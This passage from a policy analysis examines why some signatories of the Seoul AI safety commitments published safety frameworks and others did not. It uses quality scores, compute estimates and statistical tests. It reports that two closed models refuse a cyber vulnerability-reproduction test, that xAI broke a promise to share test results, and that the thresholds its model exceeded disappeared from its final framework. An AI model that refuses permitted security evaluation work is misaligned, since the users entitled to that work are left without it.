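Even the leading developers find it difficult to carry out a framework. Campos said in his talk that Anthropic removed protection against insiders from its own security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos thinks this may be part of the truth, but that the company had probably also realised it was not ready. He is guessing about motives, but his practical point is persuasive because a company that guards against insiders has to assume that any employee might be a thief.

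Companies far behind the frontier avoid much of this expense. METR allows simpler testing for models substantially below the frontier, and it asks for strong security only from developers whose models match or beat every open-weight model. That duty ends when the developer openly releases the weights. Mistral would therefore need to spend less on secure storage than an equally capable rival that kept its models closed. The expense is hardest to bear for a developer with a strong model and few people, but most developers with strong models have been able to raise money.

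### Cohere and Mistral

Cohere, a Canadian company, and Mistral both sell language models to businesses and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit opened, as part of several industry commitments, but Mistral did not publish one.

Cohere's framework focuses on its customers. The announcement begins with the privacy of their data and the security of their intellectual property. The framework, which Cohere labelled version 1.0 and promised to update, describes the company as "security-first" and explains how it helps businesses build safe products. METR finds only four of its nine common elements in the document: protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability, and a process for updating the text. The framework has no testing timetable, capability thresholds or conditions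 for halting.

Cohere does explain some of its omissions. It excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considered studies of these dangers immature and often lacking "clear theoretical threat models". Many researchers would disagree, and the argument does not cover biological weapons, which have a larger literature, but publishing the reasons lets outsiders dispute them.

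Limited capacity seems very unlikely to explain why Mistral has no framework. Mistral would have needed only enough people to write something as modest as Cohere's framework, which requires none of the expensive tests. It had found people to campaign over the wording of the EU AI Act in 2023, when the company was only a few months old.

The comparison is less useful for choosing between the other explanations, because Cohere and Mistral differ in both business model and home government. Cohere advertises security, so its framework also serves as sales material. Mistral advertises models that customers can download and control, and a document about when it would withhold a model doesn't support that message.

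### How good the published frameworks are

Capacity might still explain why a framework is poor. Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on quality. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them by importance, and scored each of the twelve frameworks against them. Scores ranged from 0 percent if the company did not mention the subject to 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored three groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies.

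The four groups count equally towards the overall score. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could arise. Analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk. Treatment covers its safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks those decisions.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
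|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
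| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of each combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. All of these practices are public, but no company comes close to that score.

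The scores don't rise with company size. The five American technology giants on the list (Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia) all score between 16 and 21 percent and average just under 19. The other seven average just over 19 but range from 8 to 34. The giants' wealth seems to have helped them produce respectable but middling frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, lead because they wrote the first frameworks and have revised them since.

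SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which ranked third, and then graded it against criteria adapted from SaferAI's own earlier work. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and removing G42 leaves the median score at 18 percent. But G42's rank is weak evidence that outside help makes frameworks better in general, because it may only make a framework more like what the helper recommends.

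Small differences in score mean little. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI counts only what companies promise in their frameworks, while AI Lab Watch considers more of what they do.

Magic's results show where a small staff is a disadvantage. Magic scored higher than Microsoft on identifying risks (12 percent against 7) and slightly higher on analysing them (14 against 13), but much lower on safeguards (8 against 28) and governance (10 against 25). Two dozen people can work out and write down what might go wrong more easily than they can promise several layers of security or a committee independent of the people building the model. One pair of companies is weak evidence, but the pattern matches what the capacity explanation predicts about the quality of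 frameworks.

Much of the weakness has causes other than a shortage of expertise, though. Companies fall furthest behind their peers' best practices on governance, where the median score is 20 percent and those practices combined would earn 75. The gap is much smaller in analysis and evaluation, where a shortage of expertise should matter most, at 17 percent against 39. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. Immature methods would explain why no company does well at analysis, but not the low scores on governance. Large companies know how to put an executive in charge of risk and involve internal auditors, yet the median score for the first is zero and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the second.

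Similarly, no company reached 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. Campos believes some developers probably estimate their risks in private and keep the figures out of their frameworks because they would look bad. If he is right, better-staffed companies would also leave them out.

Limited capacity is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference between Magic's framework and Microsoft's. It is a poor explanation for the richest companies' modest scores, and a worse one for why some companies published nothing.

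### Declining to promise

It is arguably more honest for a small company to publish no framework than to promise laboratory trials or protection against determined thieves that it knows it cannot provide. SaferAI's scoring method strengthens this argument because it takes commitments at face value, so a company that promises more than it can deliver outranks one that promises little and keeps its word. SaferAI acknowledges this and cites xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them. SaferAI adds that Grok 4 exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework when evaluators tested its hacking skills. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

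Caution of this kind is a good reason to write a modest framework, and several signatories wrote one. Magic promised to develop its tests before it deployed the models that would need them. G42 gave itself a year to set up parts of its system. Cohere left out certain risks and explained why. A company that used METR's pre-frontier template would commit to running benchmarks that need few resources right away, and more demanding tests only if its scores rose.

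The defence is stronger for a developer whose best model had already caught up with the leaders of early 2024. It would skip the inexpensive early stage and need qualified evaluators, an outside reviewer and a readiness to halt development as soon as it published. Such a company might well hesitate, but it had already made the hardest of these promises in Seoul, where it agreed to halt if it could not reduce the risk enough, and a careful company would have considered its testing budget before signing.

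Fear of legal trouble under California's frontier AI law doesn't explain why some developers missed the Paris deadline, because the state passed the law months later. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, which could make lawyers nervous about detailed promises.

A company that held back its framework out of caution could also have said so. Samsung, IBM and Mistral have all publicly described or defended their approach to safety, and none of them said it was waiting to publish a framework because it could not yet run the tests. Among the laggards, the excuse would fit Inflection best, because it had lost so many of its staff.

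## Model size, legal thresholds and what changed when rules became binding

A developer with few testers could still have written a modest framework, as Cohere and Magic did. A developer whose models were too weak to be dangerous might more reasonably have wondered what to put in one. This is the simplest form of the business-model explanation, and outsiders can check it without guessing at motives. They can estimate the size of the models built by developers that published late or never, and compare it with the size thresholds now in law.

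Lawmakers measure a model's size by its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a law places duties on the developer. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because a more efficient design can produce the same ability with less of it. But ability tends to rise with compute, and a developer can calculate the total before anyone has tested the model.

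### Where the laws draw the line

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations). A developer that reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that five to fifteen providers would be in scope, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act.

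California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. Only developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold to a decree, and the government's draft also used 10^26.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
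|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP or more, in the draft decree |
| Binding | No | Yes, though the Code is only one way to comply | Yes | Yes, with at least a year's grace on fines |
| Start | Framework due February 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who sees the developer's risk documents | The public | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The public | The science ministry |

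None of these laws placed duties on a developer in February 2025, but their thresholds are still useful for comparison because officials set them without having in mind the excuses of developers that published late or never.

### The laggards' models at the deadline

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much computation developers used to train well-known models. The estimate is simple when a developer discloses enough, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the EU threshold and nearly the same as Epoch's figure.

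When a developer discloses little, Epoch must rely on indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores or reports of how many chips the company had. Its figures for Mistral and Zhipu are based on such evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For each laggard, the table lists a large model it had trained before the deadline.

| Laggard | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
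| xAI | Grok-2, August 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Mistral | Large 2, July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate, from indirect evidence |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Zhipu | GLM-4, January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate, from indirect evidence |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, November 2023 | About 10^25 | The company's own figure |
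| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | About 2 × 10^24 | Reported chips and training time |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 8B, October 2024 | 6 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | Unknown | |
| Samsung | Gauss 2, November 2024 | Unknown | |

Five of the ten laggards were therefore at or above the EU threshold when they missed the deadline. Epoch also estimated the first Mistral Large, from February 2024, at 1.1 × 10^25, which makes Mistral's inclusion a little more certain. Zhipu and Inflection are close enough to the threshold that either could be on the other side of it.

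MiniMax and Samsung, whose training compute is unknown, were probably below the threshold of 10^25 operations. MiniMax-Text-01 uses about 46 billion parameters for each token, so its training would have had to cover some 36 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice what DeepSeek used for its V3 model a month earlier. For Samsung, the estimate is easiest for the phone models that its framework covers. One with three billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

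The later Falcon models are also far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The largest Falcon-H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, would need 49 trillion training tokens to reach it, and the institute's smallest models could not reach it even if trained on all the text that exists. These figures are consistent with Al Bannai's account of a retreat from the frontier. By February 2025 the institute's biggest model was seventeen months old, and its training compute had not exceeded the threshold.

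Model size therefore only partly supports the business-model explanation. It could explain why the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and perhaps MiniMax published no framework, and why IBM and Samsung published odd documents. It does not easily explain why Mistral and Zhipu published nothing, since both had trained models on the scale of the original GPT-4, or why G42 published on time, since its Arabic models were well below the threshold.

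A defender of this explanation could object that the Seoul definition of frontier AI rises with the leading models, which had grown by then. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released a week after the Paris summit opened, took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about twenty times as much as Mistral Large 2. By that comparison, xAI was the only developer at the frontier among those that published late or never. The objection has some merit, but it would also excuse most of the companies that published on time, and none of them used it.

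### How much computation went into Mistral Large 4

Mistral's newest large model, Large 4, is the best test of whether model size still excuses the company. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. It has not said how many FLOP the training took, but the chip count makes an estimate possible.

Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so all 3,800 together could perform 9.5 × 10^18. Press reports put the training time at about two months, and 60 days is 5.2 million seconds. At full speed for that long, the chips would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations.

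No training run gets near that ceiling, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Developers commonly achieve about a third of it, and DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply 33 percent. At 35 percent, Large 4's training comes to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold and well below the Californian one.

The answer depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

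| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | Against the EU line of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 35 percent of the 16-bit peak | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above |
| 30 days instead of 60 | 0.9 × 10^25 | Below |
| 90 days instead of 60 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| 20 percent of the peak instead of 35 | 0.98 × 10^25 | Just below |
| 50 percent of the peak instead of 35 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Above |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed | 3.4 × 10^25 | Above |
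| 8-bit numbers and no idle time at all | 9.8 × 10^25 | Above |

Even the last row, which is physically unrealistic, puts two months of training just under 10^26, so Large 4 would not have reached California's threshold under any realistic assumption. At 35 percent, it would have crossed the EU threshold after about five weeks.

After the preview, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). If the whole cluster had worked on this at the same rate, it would have added 0.6 × 10^25 to the total. The actual increase must be lower, because Mistral was serving the preview to customers from the same infrastructure.

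A second method, based on parameters and training tokens, casts some doubt on the estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts of which only a few work on any token. News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, citing the model's technical documentation, reports that four of 128 experts work at each step, plus one that is always active, for a total of about 52 billion active parameters. Mistral's launch post gave 49 billion. With the lower figure, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would correspond to 59 trillion tokens, about four times what DeepSeek used for V3. Even 10^25 FLOP would take 34 trillion. Mistral may have used that much, since its data covered more than 160 languages as well as images, but it may have trained for less time than the press reports suggest, or had more idle chips.

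Large 4 is therefore more likely than not to be above 10^25, but nobody outside Mistral can be sure, and news.at found nothing in the company's documents about how the model is classed under EU law. Mistral's governance pages list the previous model, Large 3 from December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk.

That label is plausible. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which have about two-fifths of the speed. At 35 percent of their peak, they would have needed sixteen weeks to reach 10^25 operations. So Mistral appears to have exceeded the threshold in 2024, fallen below it in 2025 with a better model that took less compute to train, and then probably exceeded it again in 2026. Anyone using compute to decide whether a framework suits Mistral would have had to change their answer twice in two years.

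Mistral's advertising is stronger evidence of whether Large 4 belongs at the frontier. In its launch post, Mistral ranks the model among the top five on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find and fix security flaws. On one of the index's tests, in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, Mistral reports a score of 82 percent, the highest of any model. Mistral also claims to beat the best closed models at locating objects in images. The vulnerability result partly flatters Large 4, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse to do that test and so score near zero. Still, a company that markets its model as one of the five best at a dangerous skill can hardly argue that a promise about the most advanced models does not apply to it.

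### Who gets to read a framework under the EU Code

Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software. The European Commission also lists it as a signatory. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of general-purpose models. The Commission describes the third, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

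A provider in that group has to write a safety framework much like the one the Seoul commitments call for. The framework covers thresholds and safeguards, when the provider will run tests during a model's life, who inside the company decides whether to go ahead, and what influence outsiders have on that decision. METR (2025) reads the Code as also requiring the provider to explain how it will carry out five further commitments, which range from identifying risks to protecting the model from theft.

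The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also sets a higher standard than the Seoul commitments. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A four-page framework like Cohere's would be unlikely to meet that standard.

The developer sends the full framework to the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, within days of approving it. It also sends a report on each model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it. The framework has to be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

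The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their framework and model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets. A developer can also skip the summaries if its models are no more dangerous than others that have already passed a systemic risk assessment. The Code does not require the AI Office to publish what it receives.

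Mistral may therefore have been right when it told the AI Safety Index in July 2026 that it obeys the Act. Large 3, its latest Large model at the time, did not need a framework by Mistral's own classification. Large 2 did not need one yet, because models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If the estimate above is right, Mistral's obligations changed with Large 4. It would have had to notify the Commission, approve a framework and hand it over before opening the preview on 6 October. It may have done so. Outsiders could find out from Mistral or from the Commission's list of models with systemic risk, which the Act requires the Commission to publish.

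The Act relieves developers of freely licensed open-weight models from some paperwork, but according to news.at, this relief does not cover models with systemic risk. Large 4 might not have qualified anyway, since anyone who wants to sell access to it as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

### Three weeks between preview and release

Mistral released Large 4 in stages. Under the plan described in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the public could at first use the model only through Mistral's own servers, where the company monitored for malicious requests and blocked them automatically. Cybersecurity firms and state authorities tested a less restricted version through a separate, private connection. Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October and did so on the 29th.

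This order is sensible because it puts the irreversible step last, after people with relevant skills have had a chance to object. Large AI developers without a framework have often done less.

Mistral announced the release date on the day the testing began. It did not say which results would have led it to delay or withhold the weights, which a safety framework has to specify. Large 4 was also still in training during the preview, and CNA reports that the released version was an upgrade that drew on the tests. If the three extra weeks made the model better at coding and cyber defence, as Mistral says, they may also have made it better at attacks, which the firms that tested the earlier version in early October could not have measured.

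Mistral conceded that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said that it had adjusted its safeguards in response. By its own account, the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests on three public tests, the highest rate among open models. That figure applies to the model as Mistral ships it. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* repeats the company's warning that the weights do not include the protections on its servers, so anyone who runs Large 4 on their own machines has to build new ones.

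Mistral applies much stricter terms to a more capable version for professional security work. According to the news site Arab48, partners such as Orange Cyberdefense have to pass a check and accept contractual limits, and may only test systems that they own or have explicit permission to examine. Mistral clearly knows how to write conditions for access to a dangerous capability, and it wrote them for the version it can control. This fits the business-model explanation rather well, since Mistral could not enforce those conditions on the version it gives away.

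The commercial reason to give the model away had also grown stronger. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which made European customers more interested in a supplier that Washington could not cut off. Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that customers had complained that they could not use closed models to defend themselves.

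Mistral probably did not publish a safety framework with the weights. It presented the release as a model for programmers and security teams. news.at, which worked from that announcement and the technical documentation on Hugging Face, reports test scores, licence terms and safeguards but no framework. Arab48 mentions a risk assessment, but that is closer to what the Code calls a model report, because it describes one model and does not bind the company's decisions about the next one, as a framework would. News coverage is weaker evidence of absence than the Future of Life Institute's check in June, but Mistral would have had good reason to mention a framework if it had finally kept its promise seventeen months after criticism began.

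Money was not an obstacle for Mistral by then. It had raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round that Samsung Electronics led. Samsung is also a signatory and has only a substitute document, so it could not credibly press Mistral to publish a framework.

### What the laggards did as the rules began

If government pressure decides which developers publish safety frameworks, the late ones should have published around the dates when binding rules took effect. The EU's duties began in August 2025, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and South Korea's followed on 22 January.

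The closest thing to a response came from xAI, which signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code at the end of July 2025 and published its final framework in August. The timing fits the home-government explanation if the EU counts as a home government, and xAI's models were far above the 10^25 threshold. But xAI was already overdue on its own promise, and critics had been saying so. The Code also did not require it to publish the full text. The EU rules probably influenced the month of publication, but it is much less clear that xAI would not have published without them.

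IBM signed the whole Code in the same summer. This committed it to little on safety, because none of its known Granite models came near the legal threshold above which the safety chapter applies. IBM has now agreed to two sets of promises about severe risk and has not had to write down a risk threshold under either. In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, the Code was shallow for IBM, meaning that it required little change in what IBM did.

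Z.ai did not sign the Code. The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, so being Chinese does not exempt Z.ai, but the company still had no published framework in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. The Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI did not sign either. The safety duties would not have applied to the institute anyway, because its models are far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

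California's law most closely resembles the Seoul commitments because it requires a public framework, but it had the least effect on the companies that published late or never. Its size and revenue thresholds exclude nearly all of them, and xAI, the clearest exception, had published its framework four months before the law took effect. Most companies the law covers already had frameworks in 2024.

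South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is higher than the training compute of any model Samsung or Naver is known to have trained. Naver's new framework uses the "high-impact" category from the Act, which is not based on compute. Five months after the Act took effect, Samsung still offered its on-device document.

The binding rules never applied to most of the companies without a safety framework. Of the eight that had none at the end of 2025, only Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection had trained a model at or near the EU threshold before the Seoul deadline, and Inflection had since stopped competing to build large models. EU pressure could therefore have affected only two of the eight, which is too few to judge the effect of pressure in general.

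The compute thresholds also make it harder to separate a company's business model from its government's indifference as explanations. When a law exempts small models, a company that builds only small models faces no official pressure, so the lack of pressure follows from its business model. IBM can correctly say that no government requires it to set a threshold for biological weapons, but a regulator would reply that this is because IBM's models are too small to matter.

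The pressure on Mistral is still growing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order it to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to announce a request for documents, so outsiders may never learn whether it has asked Mistral for a framework, but they would notice a summary on Mistral's website. If a summary appears in the months after Large 4, the AI Office will be the obvious reason, because Mistral will still have the same open-weight business, the same sceptical chief executive and roughly the same staff.

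## All three explanations tested on the twenty signatories

The Commission's dealings with Mistral may eventually provide a clean test of one explanation on one company. The record of all twenty signatories already allows a cruder test of all three, by checking whether publication of a framework correlated with a company's country (home government), wealth (capacity) or model size (business model).

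### Coding the companies

This section counts a company as having published a safety framework if METR listed its document as one in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed the same twelve companies that METR listed, and Zhang and colleagues also count eight signatories that broke the promise, so the totals are not in dispute. The doubtful cases are Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, and IBM and Samsung, which issued substitute documents.

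Home country means the location of the headquarters, as in the Seoul text. No country except the United States has more than three signatories, so the test compares American companies with all the others. This is a weak test of the home-government explanation, because that explanation is about what governments did. G42 is hard to classify because it also had to satisfy American partners.

A large technology group is a company that was already among the world's biggest technology businesses before it sold language models. Size is a proxy for evaluation capacity, which outsiders cannot see. It is a poor proxy, since Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the two best-scoring frameworks and don't count as large. Naver and G42 are big in their home countries and could arguably count as large.

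A company meets the model-size condition if, by February 2025, it had released a model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Inflection is the most doubtful case because its estimate is exactly 10^25. Mistral is also doubtful. Epoch's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size would put Mistral Large 2 just under the threshold. Zhipu is less doubtful, since Epoch's estimate for its GLM-4-Plus is 3.6 × 10^25.

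| Signatory | Published by end of 2025 | Home country | Large technology group | Model of 10^25 FLOP by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | United States | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | United States | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Canada | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | United Arab Emirates | No | No |
| Google | Yes | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | United States | No | No |
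| Meta | Yes | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | United States | Yes | No |
| Naver | Yes | South Korea | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | United States | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | United States | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | United States | No | Yes |
| 01.AI | No | China | No | No |
| IBM | No | United States | Yes | No |
| Inflection | No | United States | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | China | No | No |
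| Mistral | No | France | No | Yes |
| Samsung | No | South Korea | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | United Arab Emirates | No | No |
| Zhipu | No | China | No | Yes |

### How often chance would do the same

Nine of the eleven American signatories published frameworks, compared with three of the nine others. With so few companies, this gap could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the factor being tested made no difference.

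The test takes as fixed that eleven of the twenty companies are American, nine are not, and twelve published. If nationality made no difference, each of the 125,970 possible sets of twelve companies would be equally likely to be the publishers. Nine American companies can be chosen from eleven in 55 ways, and three others from nine in 84 ways, so 4,620 of those sets (55 × 84) contain exactly nine American companies. The more lopsided splits are counted in the same way.

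| American companies that published | Others that published | Ways it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 55 × 84 = 4,620 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 × 36 = 396 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| Total | | 5,025 |

Dividing 5,025 by 125,970 gives 0.04. This one-sided result suits someone who expected, before looking at the data, that American companies would publish more often. Someone with no such expectation should also count the equally surprising splits in the other direction, with only three or four American publishers. Those splits add 3,135 ways and bring the two-sided result to 0.06.

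Each figure is the probability that luck alone would produce such a gap, not the probability that nationality made no difference. Four percent is low but not very low, particularly when one tests several factors in the hope of finding an effect.

The other two factors explain publication much less well. Five of the seven large technology groups published, compared with seven of the other thirteen signatories, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39 percent of the time. If Naver and G42 are counted as large, the comparison becomes seven of nine against five of eleven, and the probability falls to 16 percent. Six of the nine developers with a large model published, compared with six of the other eleven, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 46 percent of the time.

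The model-size result is fragile because Inflection and Mistral, two of the three developers that count against the explanation, may not belong above the line. Moving Inflection below it lowers the figure to 0.26, and moving Mistral as well lowers it to 0.11. Better estimates of the two models' sizes could therefore change the result from no relationship to a modest one.

With only twenty companies, a p-value above 0.05 is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the test could easily miss a real advantage for rich companies. The p-value for the large groups would have fallen below 0.05 only if all seven had published. With six of seven, it would have been 0.11.

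### Changing the rules

The next table shows the three tests repeated under other rules. Each cell gives the share of signatories that published in the group expected to publish more, the share among the rest, and the one-sided test result.

| Rule | American against others | Large groups against others | Large models against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coded above | 9/11 against 3/9: 0.04 | 5/7 against 7/13: 0.39 | 6/9 against 6/11: 0.46 |
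| Substitute documents count | 10/11 against 4/9: 0.04 | 7/7 against 7/13: 0.04 | 6/9 against 8/11: 0.78 |
| Only frameworks with capability thresholds count | 8/11 against 1/9: 0.01 | 4/7 against 5/13: 0.37 | 5/9 against 4/11: 0.34 |
| Cut-off in February 2025 | 7/11 against 3/9: 0.18 | 4/7 against 6/13: 0.50 | 4/9 against 6/11: 0.82 |
| Original sixteen signatories only | 7/9 against 3/7: 0.18 | 4/6 against 6/10: 0.61 | 5/8 against 5/8: 0.70 |
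| Chinese companies left out | 9/11 against 3/6: 0.21 | 5/7 against 7/10: 0.69 | 6/8 against 6/9: 0.56 |

American companies are ahead in every row, but chance could plausibly explain the gap in half of them. The gap depends a good deal on the three Chinese companies. Without them, a gap as large as the one that remains would occur by chance about one time in five.

The February cut-off weakens the result because xAI and Nvidia, both American, then count as late. Accepting xAI's draft lowers the figure to 0.09. METR (2025) already counted twelve frameworks in March, so a cut-off at the end of that month would reproduce the first row.

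The capacity explanation fits best if substitute documents count, because every large company then published something, while several small ones published nothing. Large companies have lawyers and policy staff who will produce a document when a deadline arrives. But Magic, a very small company, stated the thresholds that IBM and Samsung left out.

Requiring capability thresholds gives the strongest result in the table, since G42 is then the only company outside the United States that qualifies.

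### Factors that go together

Six of the seven large groups are American, and so are seven of the nine developers with a large model. One factor may therefore seem to matter only because it overlaps with another. With twenty companies, we can only compare similar companies and accept very small comparison groups.

Among American signatories, company size and model size made little difference. Five of the six large groups published a framework, as did four of the five smaller companies. Six of the seven developers with a large model published, as did three of the four without one. Outside the United States, neither of the two developers with a large model published, while three of the seven without one did. American companies therefore published more often than others of roughly the same size, but the differences by size mostly disappear when nationality is held constant.

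Five of the nine American frameworks appeared after the American government had lost interest in them, so it would be a mistake to credit the government with that difference. Something else common among American developers probably explains much of it, and an earlier study of a different promise suggests what that might be.

### The White House commitments as a comparison

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments covered a similar number of companies, but the promise it examined is harder to check. Two researchers separately scored each of the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

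The Seoul count is more reliable than the White House study because checking whether a company such as Mistral has published a framework doesn't require two scorers. It also contains far less information, since it treats Anthropic and Cohere as the same. The White House study scored companies on a 31-step scale, and the scores ranged from 13.3 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI, with a standard deviation of 19.5.

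On the finer scale, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. If membership made no difference, the members would take all six top places by chance once in 8,008 times. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signatories' business better.

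The forum's six members in that study were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six also signed in Seoul and published on time. Of the other fourteen signatories, four had published by the February cut-off and six by the end of 2025. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven half a percent of the time with the February cut-off and 2 percent of the time with the later one. No factor in the coded table separates publishers from non-publishers as well as forum membership does, whichever cut-off is used.

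Without the forum's members, the American advantage shrinks to three of five American signatories against three of nine others, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Much of the apparent national difference may therefore come from a small group of leading developers that happen to be American.

Forum membership is hard to interpret, though. Nobody proposed it as a predictor in advance, and a split noticed after seeing the results will look more predictive than it is. Membership also overlaps with both the capacity and business-model explanations. The forum publishes technical reports on how to implement frameworks, which is the kind of outside help that matters under the capacity explanation, and its members compete at the frontier, where the commitments clearly apply to their business. A company that wanted to work on severe risks also had reason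 both to join the forum and to write a framework, so membership itself may have had no effect.

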